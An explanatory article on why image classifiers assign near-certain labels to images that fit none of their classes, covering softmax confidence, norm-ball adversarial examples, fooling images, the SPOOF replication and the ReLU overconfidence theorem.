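# Confident classifier errors on images that belong to no class or lie outside norm balls

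## Closed label sets, confidence scores and norm balls

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The list may have two labels or, for the widely used ImageNet-1K collection of photographs, a thousand. By the mid-2010s, the best classifiers made few mistakes on new photographs that resembled their training data. On other pictures they can make serious mistakes, often with confidence scores close to 100 percent.

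Research on these failures has mostly studied photographs that a classifier labels correctly until their pixels are altered by amounts too small for people to notice. Two kinds of image do not fit this pattern. None images are those that people would put in none of the listed classes, so a classifier that has to pick from the list is wrong whatever it picks. Other images show a listed thing that people recognize at once, but they can't be made by slightly altering an image whose label is already known.

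Three images illustrate the different cases. The first is a sharp photograph of verdigris, the green crust on old copper. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses verdigris as an example of something that ImageNet-1K does not list. The second is a square of random static. The third is a photograph, taken from below, of a bird hanging upside down from a branch, given to a classifier that has "bird" among its labels.

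### What a softmax score measures

Suppose the list has $K$ classes. For an image $x$ a neural network computes $K$ numbers $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, one per class and of any size or sign. These are the logits, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest one. To turn logits into something that looks like probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j(x))}$$

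This formula is old but still used. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on deciding when to accept an image classifier's answer, uses it to set up a ten-class problem. The largest $p_k$ is the classifier's confidence.

Take a classifier with three classes, and three images that produce the following logits.

| Logits (bird, bicycle, teapot) | Softmax output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 |
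| −8, −9, −10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 |
| −4, −7, −10 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.95 |

Each row of outputs adds up to one because the formula divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. This is as true for an image of verdigris or static as for one of a bird. The top two rows differ by ten in every logit but have the same outputs, because the common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels. The outputs therefore depend only on the differences between logits. For example, the ratio of the bird score to the bicycle score is $\exp(z_{\text{bird}} - z_{\text{bicycle}})$.

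The bottom row is the troublesome one. All three logits are well below zero. If each class had its own yes-or-no score, computed with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, "bird" would get less than 2 percent. Softmax gives it 95 percent, because bird beats bicycle and teapot by a wide margin. So confidence compares the classes with one another, and a high value does not imply that any of them is in the picture. (The raw logits are no ready-made test for presence either. The usual training loss depends on the same gaps, so training does not pin down their overall level.)

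*Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) uses the term "closed world assumption" for the underlying premise that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a classifier for cats and dogs. Given a cactus, the classifier must still divide its probability between cat and dog. Given a photograph of both animals, it may return 0.5 and 0.5, which looks like uncertainty even if the network has detected clear features of both. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) would like a softmax classifier to spread its output almost evenly when none of the classes is present. That would be an improvement, but an even spread can also come from an image that is blurred or shows two of the classes.

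Confidence scores can still rank inputs fairly well, even if they aren't probabilities of anything. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) looks at an unfavourable case, a set of handwritten digits that includes deliberately ambiguous ones, which lower confidence on ordinary inputs. Confidence still separated ordinary from foreign inputs with an AUROC of 84 percent, meaning that the ordinary input had the higher score in about 84 of 100 random pairs of one ordinary and one foreign input. Confidence is therefore a usable signal, but far from reliable enough to be the only detector.

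### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an input made by applying what Goodfellow and colleagues call "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to a known input. Their method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's training loss, then moves every value in that direction by the same small step $\varepsilon$. In the field's standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the network GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. After a step of 0.007, it labels the image "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence, although the two pictures look identical.

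To say what "small" means, researchers choose a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change $\delta$ between two images. Two are standard:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, with every pixel value as a coordinate. The norm ball, or epsilon-ball, around an image $x$ is the set of all images $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$.

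A common choice is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ under the L-infinity norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets every value in the picture shift by up to eight levels at once, so a value of 128 could become anything from 120 to 136. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of classifiers built to withstand such changes, uses this limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. It uses 4/255 for ImageNet, and 0.5 for L2 distance on CIFAR-10.

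The two balls have different shapes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and shifting all of them by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An image with a single number shifted by 0.5, roughly half the range from black to full brightness in one colour, is still inside the L2 ball but far outside the L-infinity ball.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct label to every picture in the surrounding ball. Nobody can check every picture, so Croce and colleagues run several attacks and report the share of images the classifier still labels correctly, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. In 2021, the top classifier in their CIFAR-10 table labeled 92.23 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 66.56 percent under attacks within a ball of radius 8/255.

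The ball also supplies the correct label. Croce and colleagues rely on limits small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball, so a panda's neighbours can be labelled as pandas without a person looking at them. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about their own training method, which replaces a human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. The upside-down bird has no labelled neighbour to copy from. One can draw a ball around an image of static, but the label to copy would be "none of these", which the classifier cannot output.

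### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may submit, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call these capabilities, knowledge and goals, and argue that without a threat model, a claim to have defended a classifier is either impossible to refute or trivially false. In the common setting, the attacker may submit anything inside the ball around a test image and knows the whole model, including its parameters (the "white-box" case). Depending on the use, success may mean any wrong label or only one the attacker chose beforehand. The makers of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

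An attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits the defence is claimed to cover. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of L2 size up to 1.5, a successful attack using another kind of change is useful to know about, but Carlini and colleagues would not call it a break. By that standard, a square of static labelled "bird" does not break a norm-ball defence, because the defence never covered such images. Anyone whose camera may produce static therefore has no guarantee against this error. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" but defend it as well defined.

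Success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes this point about attacks in general. For example, a failure rate on images of static and a failure rate inside an 8/255 ball measure different things.

### Abstention and coverage

A classifier can abstain, meaning that it declines to name a class. The simplest way to do this is to set a threshold on confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a classifier that can abstain as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is the ordinary classifier and $g(x)$ is 1 if the confidence reaches a threshold $\theta$ and 0 if not. When $g(x) = 0$, the output is "don't know".

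Two numbers then describe performance. Coverage is the share of ordinary inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answered. Both are needed because a classifier that always abstains makes no errors. *ShiftGuard* treats the risk in that case as undefined rather than zero. Geifman and El-Yaniv show the trade-off between coverage and error on CIFAR-10 with a network that was right 93.54 percent of the time. With a target of at most 5 percent error, the network answered 95.96 percent of test images. Lowering the target to 1 percent reduced coverage to 78.56 percent, with a measured error of 0.92 percent.

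Their method guarantees the target with high probability, but only for inputs from the same source as the pictures used to set the threshold. Each of those pictures belonged to one of the ten classes, so the guarantee does not cover pictures of verdigris.

### Three human answers, three model answers

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that does not confine attackers to a norm ball. Defenders submit a model that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers, who have the full code and parameters, may submit any picture that all the human judges agree is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. The defence is broken if the model labels even one such bird a bicycle, or the reverse. To rule out models that abstain on everything, a defence must correctly label at least 80 percent of a private set of clean pictures.

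The judges' third option, "ambiguous / not obvious", covers both people who are sure that a picture shows neither a bird nor a bicycle and people who cannot tell. Separating these two reactions gives a grid.

| People's answer | Model names the right class | Model names a wrong class | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed class (the upside-down bird) | Correct | Confident error | A missed answer, but no error |
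| None of them (verdigris, static) | Impossible | Confident error, whichever class it is | Correct |
| Cannot tell (a distant blur) | No agreed class to match | No agreed class to contradict | Reasonable |

Confident errors occupy two cells, both in the middle column. The bottom row has none because an ambiguous image has no settled answer for the model to get wrong, though one may still object to a score of 99 percent there. The contest tests only the top row, so a model that labels static as a bird loses nothing under its rules. Other papers study the None row, using fooling images (None images optimized to score highly) and test sets of unlisted objects such as ImageNet-O.

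Researchers use different cut-offs for calling a prediction confident. On random noise, Goodfellow and colleagues count any class with a probability above 0.5 as an error. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues rendered school buses and other familiar objects in strange positions, and called a prediction "high-confidence" only at 0.7 or above. If a classifier abstains below a set threshold, every answer it does give counts as confident.

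Where an image belongs on the human side of the grid can depend on how long people see it. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people recognize such objects very well, but that their performance dropped to the level of the neural networks when the experimenters cut the viewing time. The upside-down bird, which is in the top row when people have time to look at it properly, may move to the bottom row when they only glance at it.

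### Two meanings of "natural"

The phrase "natural adversarial example" has two meanings in this literature. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for real, unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong. They collected photographs that one classifier got wrong and showed that other classifiers get them wrong too. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, use it for generated images that are meant to look like something from the original collection, or in their terms to lie on the data manifold, the thin region of input space where such images are supposed to be. They train a generative network, which turns short lists of numbers into pictures, find the list that corresponds to a given image, and search nearby lists for a picture that changes the classifier's answer. One of their generated pictures looks like a handwritten 5 with a dimmed vertical stroke, which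 a classifier reads as a 3.

The photographs of verdigris and of the bird are natural in origin, while a computer-made square of static is not. A convincing generated bird would be natural only in appearance. Whether a picture is natural in either sense does not determine whether it belongs to a listed class.

Researchers also disagree on whether unmodified photographs can be adversarial examples. *MagNet* (2017) excludes them by definition, on the grounds that every classifier errs on some ordinary images and that finding these by hand is laborious. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) includes them, since an attacker can pick one that the classifier gets wrong. The second view seems better for judging risk, because the failure is the same whether or not anyone altered the image.

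The term was still used inconsistently in 2025. *VENOM* (2025) credits it to work on real-world examples but applies it to images that its own system generates from random noise. *NatADiff* (2025) also generates its "natural" samples, but it compares them with known test-time errors using a statistical measure of similarity between image sets, and reports a closer match than an earlier generation method achieved.

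## Unrecognizable images labeled with near certainty

A program can search for an image that a classifier scores highly as "starfish" by changing an image at random, keeping the change if the score goes up, and repeating. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran searches like this for every class of two classifiers, hoping to get recognizable pictures. They mostly got static and abstract patterns, which they called fooling images. The classifiers labeled many of these images with confidence above 99 percent.

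The larger of the two classifiers, AlexNet, sorted photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes and got 42.6 percent of test photographs wrong. The smaller, LeNet, had an error rate of 0.94 percent on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### How the evolutionary search works

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores one image per class, namely the one with the highest score for that class so far. It then repeats four steps:

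1. Pick one of the stored images at random.
2. Make a copy with random changes.
3. Run the classifier on the copy and read off the scores for all classes.
4. Wherever the copy scores higher than the stored image, store the copy instead.

Because of the last step, one successful image can become the best image for several classes at once. In one run, nearly the same pattern ended up as the best for three kinds of lizard. The search uses only the classifier's scores, so anyone who can submit images and see the scores could run it.

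The effect of a random change depends on how the program represents an image. Under direct encoding, an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for MNIST and three per pixel for ImageNet, which all start at random values. Each number initially has a 10 percent chance of changing in each copy, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations (a generation is one batch of new copies). The numbers change independently, so the images look like static throughout.

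The other encoding stores a formula instead of pixels. The formula is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the position $(x, y)$ of a pixel and returns its colour. Running it at every position draws the image. The search changes the CPPN's connections, its weights, and the function each node computes, such as a sine or a Gaussian, and one small change can alter the whole image. A Gaussian of $x$ makes the image symmetrical because it has the same value at equal distances to the left and right of its centre, and a sine of $y$ makes a pattern that repeats from top to bottom.

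CPPNs can draw recognizable things. On the website PicBreeder, people bred CPPN images by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for a resulting image was often related to the name its breeder gave it. So the CPPN encoding alone does not explain why the automated search ended in unrecognizable patterns.

### Confidence by method

On MNIST, each run with direct encoding found images for all ten digits at 99.99 percent confidence in fewer than 50 generations. Runs with the CPPN encoding needed only a few generations.

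High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, the median confidence across the thousand target classes was 21.59 percent, although 45 classes had an image at 99 percent or more. With CPPNs, the median reached 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7 percent on the validation photographs it labeled correctly and 60.3 percent on all 50,000 validation photographs. A confidence threshold high enough to reject half of the CPPN patterns would therefore also reject about half of the correctly labeled photographs.

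The CPPN search did worst on dogs and cats, which account for more than a hundred of the ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted these animals less because it saw more training pictures of them. They also suggest that the softmax may be responsible, because a high score for "Japanese spaniel" requires a low one for "Blenheim spaniel", and a vaguely dog-like pattern raises both. They do not decide between these explanations, and both may be true.

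They also tried gradient ascent, which needs access to the network's parameters. It starts from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise, computes how the target class's softmax output $p_k$ would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves all pixels in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \, \nabla_x \, p_k(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this until confidence reached 99.99 percent, and again the images were mostly unrecognizable. When they added a penalty that pulls pixel values towards the average, the images became more recognizable and the average confidence fell slightly, to 98.6 percent. With stronger blurring at each step, confidence for many classes never reached 99 percent, which is expected because the search no longer maximized confidence alone.

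### Traces of the target class

Some of these images share features with their target class. The pattern for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many of the CPPN images for the digit 1 contain vertical bars. Nguyen and colleagues say that people would not name the target class from the image alone, but can often see what the classifier is responding to once they know the class.

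To score highly in the search, an image needs only features that separate one class from the other 999, not the rest of the object. Repeating a feature also seems to help. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements from their patterns, confidence dropped for many images, though usually only slightly. They take this as a sign that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. For example, a remote control with far too many buttons has the wrong shape, but that apparently doesn't lower the network's confidence.

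A few of the patterns resemble their target class, including those for baseball, matchstick, ping-pong ball and sunglasses. If people would name the object without a hint, the image is not a None image and the classifier has made no mistake. The CPPN success rates probably count some of these images as errors, so they somewhat overstate how often the classifier is wrong. This objection applies less to the static produced by direct encoding, although Nguyen and colleagues concede that someone who knows the class may sometimes make out a feature of it there.

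### Fooling images on other networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether CPPN fooling images depend only on the accidental details of one network by checking whether other networks gave them the same label. They first compared pairs of networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On ImageNet, both networks gave the same top label to an average of 64.4 percent of the images, but both assigned that label at least 99 percent confidence for only 6.1 percent of the images. The MNIST figures were 46.0 and 27.3 percent.

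They also tested each of two network designs on images evolved on the other. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7 percent of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3 percent of the images evolved on AlexNet. With a thousand labels, two networks guessing at random would agree on about one image in a thousand, so these networks clearly have something in common. But the two figures count matching labels at any level of confidence, so they do not show how often one network is confident about an image that fools the other.

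An attacker who can query several networks can search for images that fool all of them, instead of relying on transfer from one. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search against the average score of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the thousand classes had an image with an average score of at least 90 percent. Each network must have scored those images at 70 percent or higher, since the average would otherwise fall below 90 even if the other two scored 100. The median over all classes was 65.2 percent, which is weaker evidence that all three networks were fooled, because two scores near 100 percent and one near zero could produce it.

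### Random noise as a fooling image

Goodfellow and colleagues discussed these results in the appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, citing a December 2014 preprint of the work. They use an older term for None images, "rubbish class". The word "rubbish" goes back at least to Bromley and Denker's *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (1993). *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) uses "rubbish class examples" and "fooling images" as synonyms.

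Goodfellow and colleagues describe the traditional remedy as an extra output with a constant value, which stands for rubbish. In a softmax this amounts to one more logit, fixed at some number $c$:

$$p_{\text{rubbish}}(x) = \frac{\exp(c)}{\exp(c) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j(x))}$$

The ordinary softmax gave "bird" 95 percent for the logits −4, −7 and −10. With an extra logit for a rubbish class, fixed at $c = 0$, that class would get 98 percent. The constant sets a level that the logit of any other class has to exceed, but it helps only if rubbish inputs produce low logits for those other classes.

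In their own experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues generated images without a search, drawing every pixel value independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They ran 10,000 samples for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 through several classifiers, using their cut-off of 0.5 for an error.

| Classifier | Data it was built for | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
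|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate yes-or-no outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Softmax regression has no hidden layers and still failed on more than half of the samples, so depth does not cause the problem. Replacing the maxout network's softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class removed about a third of its errors, so the softmax's comparison between classes is only part of the explanation. The RBF network, in which a class scores highly only near certain stored points, made no errors. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the difference to the nearly linear behaviour of the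 other models, whose scores keep growing as an input moves away from the training data.

The MNIST pixel values in the paper run from 0 to 1, but about two thirds of the values drawn from the noise distribution fall outside that range. Most of the noise, as described, could not be stored in an ordinary image file. The paper says that a linear model becomes more confident as inputs get larger, so noise within the normal range might produce fewer errors. The figure of 98.35 percent does not measure how often a classifier would fail on images from a faulty camera.

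### Choosing the class, and whether evolution was "overkill"

Networks also assign random noise to only a few classes. Of the maxout network's errors on MNIST, 45.3 percent were labeled 5 and none were labeled 8. On CIFAR-10, about half the errors were labeled frog, and none were labeled airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck. Nguyen and colleagues had a harder task because they wanted an image for each class.

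Goodfellow and colleagues handle this with a single step. They draw a noise sample $x$ and move it in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class $i$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \nabla_x \, p(y = i \mid x)$$

If the result does not fool the classifier, the procedure is repeated with a new sample. On CIFAR-10, one step always worked for frogs and trucks, even though the classifier had never labeled noise alone as a truck. The success rate was 75.3 percent on average and 24.7 percent for airplanes, the hardest class, which therefore take about four attempts. The resulting images still look like noise, which suggests that the step did not simply draw a faint airplane.

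On this basis they call the evolutionary search "overkill (or perhaps only needed on ImageNet)". This seems fair for small images and ten classes, but they count any image classified with at least 50 percent confidence as a success, while Nguyen and colleagues were aiming for 99 percent or more. The one-step method also requires the gradient, whereas evolutionary search needs only the scores. They had no ImageNet results for it and expected it to do worse with more classes, since a step towards one class may accidentally raise the score of another.

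They also argue that the stripes and symmetries in the CPPN images come from the search procedure and are not what fools the network. On ImageNet, the noise images made with direct encoding scored only 21.59 percent, much lower than the patterned images. This seemed to count against the argument, but the score could also be low because the search stopped too early.

### Repeating the experiments in 2025

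In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) compared AlexNet with two later ImageNet classifiers by repeating both evolutionary attacks on all three. The later classifiers were ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. The researchers first used the original settings, then a larger limit of 50,000 queries per class for both encodings. A query is one run of the classifier on one image.

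Their own attack, SPOOF, is simpler than either. It starts with a black image, picks one pixel and one of its three colour channels at random, sets that channel to a random value, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. It uses no population of images and no formula. The table gives the median confidence over the thousand classes.

| Method | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
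|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, original settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

With the larger budget, static fools AlexNet as thoroughly as patterns do. The 2014 score was low because the search was too short, not because the network resisted static, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues' view on structure. Their "overkill" remark also holds up fairly well on ImageNet. An attacker who sees only scores still seems to need some search, but changing one pixel value at a time is enough.

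In the SPOOF images, only 1.25 percent (on ResNet-50) to 3.62 percent (on ViT-B/16) of the pixels differ from black, or roughly 600 to 1,800 dots in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Scattered dots seem unlikely to contain the features of a starfish in any sense that people would accept, so high confidence evidently does not require the traces of real objects found in the CPPN images.

The mean confidence of SPOOF images was 75.42 percent on AlexNet and 79.53 percent on ResNet-50, far below the medians, so the attack failed on a minority of classes. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41 percent, so it failed on hardly any. ViT-B/16 also took the fewest queries to fool with unstructured images, reaching a median confidence of 95 percent after about 13,700 SPOOF queries. Its newer design and better accuracy on photographs did not make it more resistant. This doesn't show that transformers in general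 are easier to fool, because only three networks were tested and they differ in many ways besides age.

Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 "arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier", a generous description because the design dates from 2020. Their results extend the history to designs from that year, but we can't infer from them how classifiers designed in 2025 would fare.

### Starting from a photograph

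A different construction begins with a picture that the classifier gets right. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, turns the norm ball inside out. The changed image $x'$ must lie at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from the original $x$, and the classifier $f$ must still give the original label $y$:

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

Each step of the attack changes the pixels to strengthen the original label. If the image is still inside the ball, the program moves it out to the surface. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network kept the original label every time, with confidence close to 100 percent, even at an L2 distance of 16, where the objects had become coloured noise. Borji counts these labels as correct because they match the original photograph, but they are confident errors when people can no longer see the object in the image.

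Borji tested whether people really see nothing in the images by asking five participants, who could answer "cannot tell". They recognized 85 percent of the unaltered images and 8 percent of those at distance 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83 percent of the time. The 8 percent is one correct answer out of 12, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is too large to be an accident of the small sample.

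These images may still contain traces of the original photograph, since the attack adds to it rather than replacing it. At the largest distance, CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and captions, still picked the right class out of ten for 24 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10 percent for guessing. SPOOF starts from a black canvas, so its images contain no such traces and show more clearly that a classifier can be highly confident when no real object is present.

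Borji's images also transfer less well to a second network as the pictures become more complex. The second network assigned the same label to at least 95 percent of the altered MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, the share was 50 or 23 percent, depending on which of two networks the attack had used. For photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it was about 10 percent and fell to zero at the largest distance.

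## Why confidence stays high far from the training data

Suppose a classifier sorts a single number $x$ into class A or class B. Training examples of class A lie near $x = 1$, and those of class B lie near $x = -1$. One possible classifier has the logits $x$ for A and $-x$ for B. Another has the logits $5e^{-(x-1)^2}$ and $5e^{-(x+1)^2}$, two bumps centred on the training examples. Both put the boundary at zero and label every training example correctly.

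| Input $x$ | Confidence in A, linear logits | Confidence in A, bump logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.52 |
| 5 | above 0.9999 | about 0.5 |

At $x = 5$, far from any training example, the linear classifier is more confident than it is at $x = 1$, because its two logits differ by $2x$, which grows with $x$. In the other classifier, both bumps are almost zero at $x = 5$, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives the two classes nearly equal probability. Measuring accuracy on test examples near 1 and −1 would not reveal this difference. Most image classifiers behave more like the linear one, partly because near-linear networks are easier to train.

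### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues trace adversarial examples to this kind of linearity. Take a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\eta$ is the list of changes and $m$ is the average size of a weight, then

$$w^\top (x + \eta) - w^\top x = w^\top \eta \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

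An attacker reaches this maximum by moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the score rises by about 4.8, which multiplies the odds between two classes by more than 100. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by less than 0.1.

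Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close to it by design. The popular ReLU and maxout units, and the LSTM units used for sequences, all behave in very linear ways because this makes optimization easier. Their one-step attack, which treats the network as linear, works on both deep and shallow models. On MNIST, it made a softmax regression misclassify 99.9 percent of the test images with an average confidence of 79.3 percent, and a maxout network misclassify 89.4 percent with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

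The same arithmetic applies to larger steps. If a small change to an input raises a linear score, a change a hundred times as long in the same direction raises it a hundred times as much, whether or not the result still looks like an image of anything. This fits the high error rates on random noise in the previous section. But the argument is about approximately linear models, so it doesn't show whether a trained deep network keeps getting more confident as inputs move away from the training data.

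### The ReLU theorem and the RBF theorem

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks it does. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem covers networks of ReLU units (or a close variant, the leaky ReLU) with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling. Such a network cuts the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region $r$ its logits are exactly linear, up to a constant:

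$$z(x) = V_r\, x + a_r$$

The matrix $V_r$ has one row per class. Suppose that no $V_r$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

For almost every input, multiplying all pixel values by a large enough number $\alpha$ brings confidence as close to 100 percent as one likes. The exceptions have zero volume.

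The proof follows the ray that starts at zero and runs through $x$. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them forever. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is its row of the matrix. The gap between the leading class and any other class $j$ is

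$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)^\top x + (a_k - a_j)$$

and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ does. Softmax depends only on such gaps, so it tends to 1. With two identical rows the gap could stay constant, which is why the theorem needs its condition. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output is constant anyway.

The second theorem in the paper covers RBF networks, the many-dimensional version of the two bumps. Their logits are

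$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|_2^2}$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training inputs, $c_{kl}$ are learned weights and $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |c_{jl} - c_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes. If

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\delta)}\right)$$

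then every class gets a probability within $\delta$ of $1/K$. For the two bumps above, $K = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$. With $\delta = 0.01$ the required distance is about 2.5, so beyond $x = 3.5$ the theorem guarantees a confidence between 0.49 and 0.51.

RBF networks have not replaced ReLU networks, because they recognize too little. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, so it detects most members of a class but also many other inputs. An RBF unit responds only to inputs near one point, and it fails when the image is significantly transformed. Hein and colleagues left open whether some other class of neural networks could have a similar guarantee.

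### Temperature scaling and rejection thresholds

Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfident classifiers. It divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x)/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j(x)/T)}$$

In the linear example, $T = 10$ lowers confidence at $x = 5$ from above 0.9999 to 0.73, but confidence at $x = 50$ is then the same as it was at $x = 5$ without scaling. Dividing by $T$ makes confidence rise more slowly with distance, but the limit in the theorem is still 1. Confidence at $x = 1$ also falls, to 0.55, so a threshold that accepts the training examples still accepts everything further out.

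Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold fails for the same reason. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method can detect these inputs from the classifier's outputs alone. The constant rubbish logit from the previous section doesn't help in the linear example either. With a third logit fixed at 0, class A still gets a probability of 0.993 at $x = 5$, and the rubbish class is most probable at $x = 0$, between the two groups of training examples.

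### Images have bounded pixel values

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1 (full brightness), so a scaled image $\alpha x$ soon stops being a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much of the effect remains. They generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise and multiplied each one by the smallest $\alpha$ that brought confidence to 99.9 percent. They then set all values above 1 to 1 to make the images valid again.

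| Classifier trained on | Median $\alpha$ | Still above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it leaves about 88 percent of the values at full brightness. The picture is nearly white with scattered darker or coloured specks, and nobody would assign it to a class. So the scaling used in the theorem produces confident errors on valid images too, although the theorem does not guarantee them after clipping. The theorem gives no reason to expect confident errors on a properly exposed photograph of verdigris.

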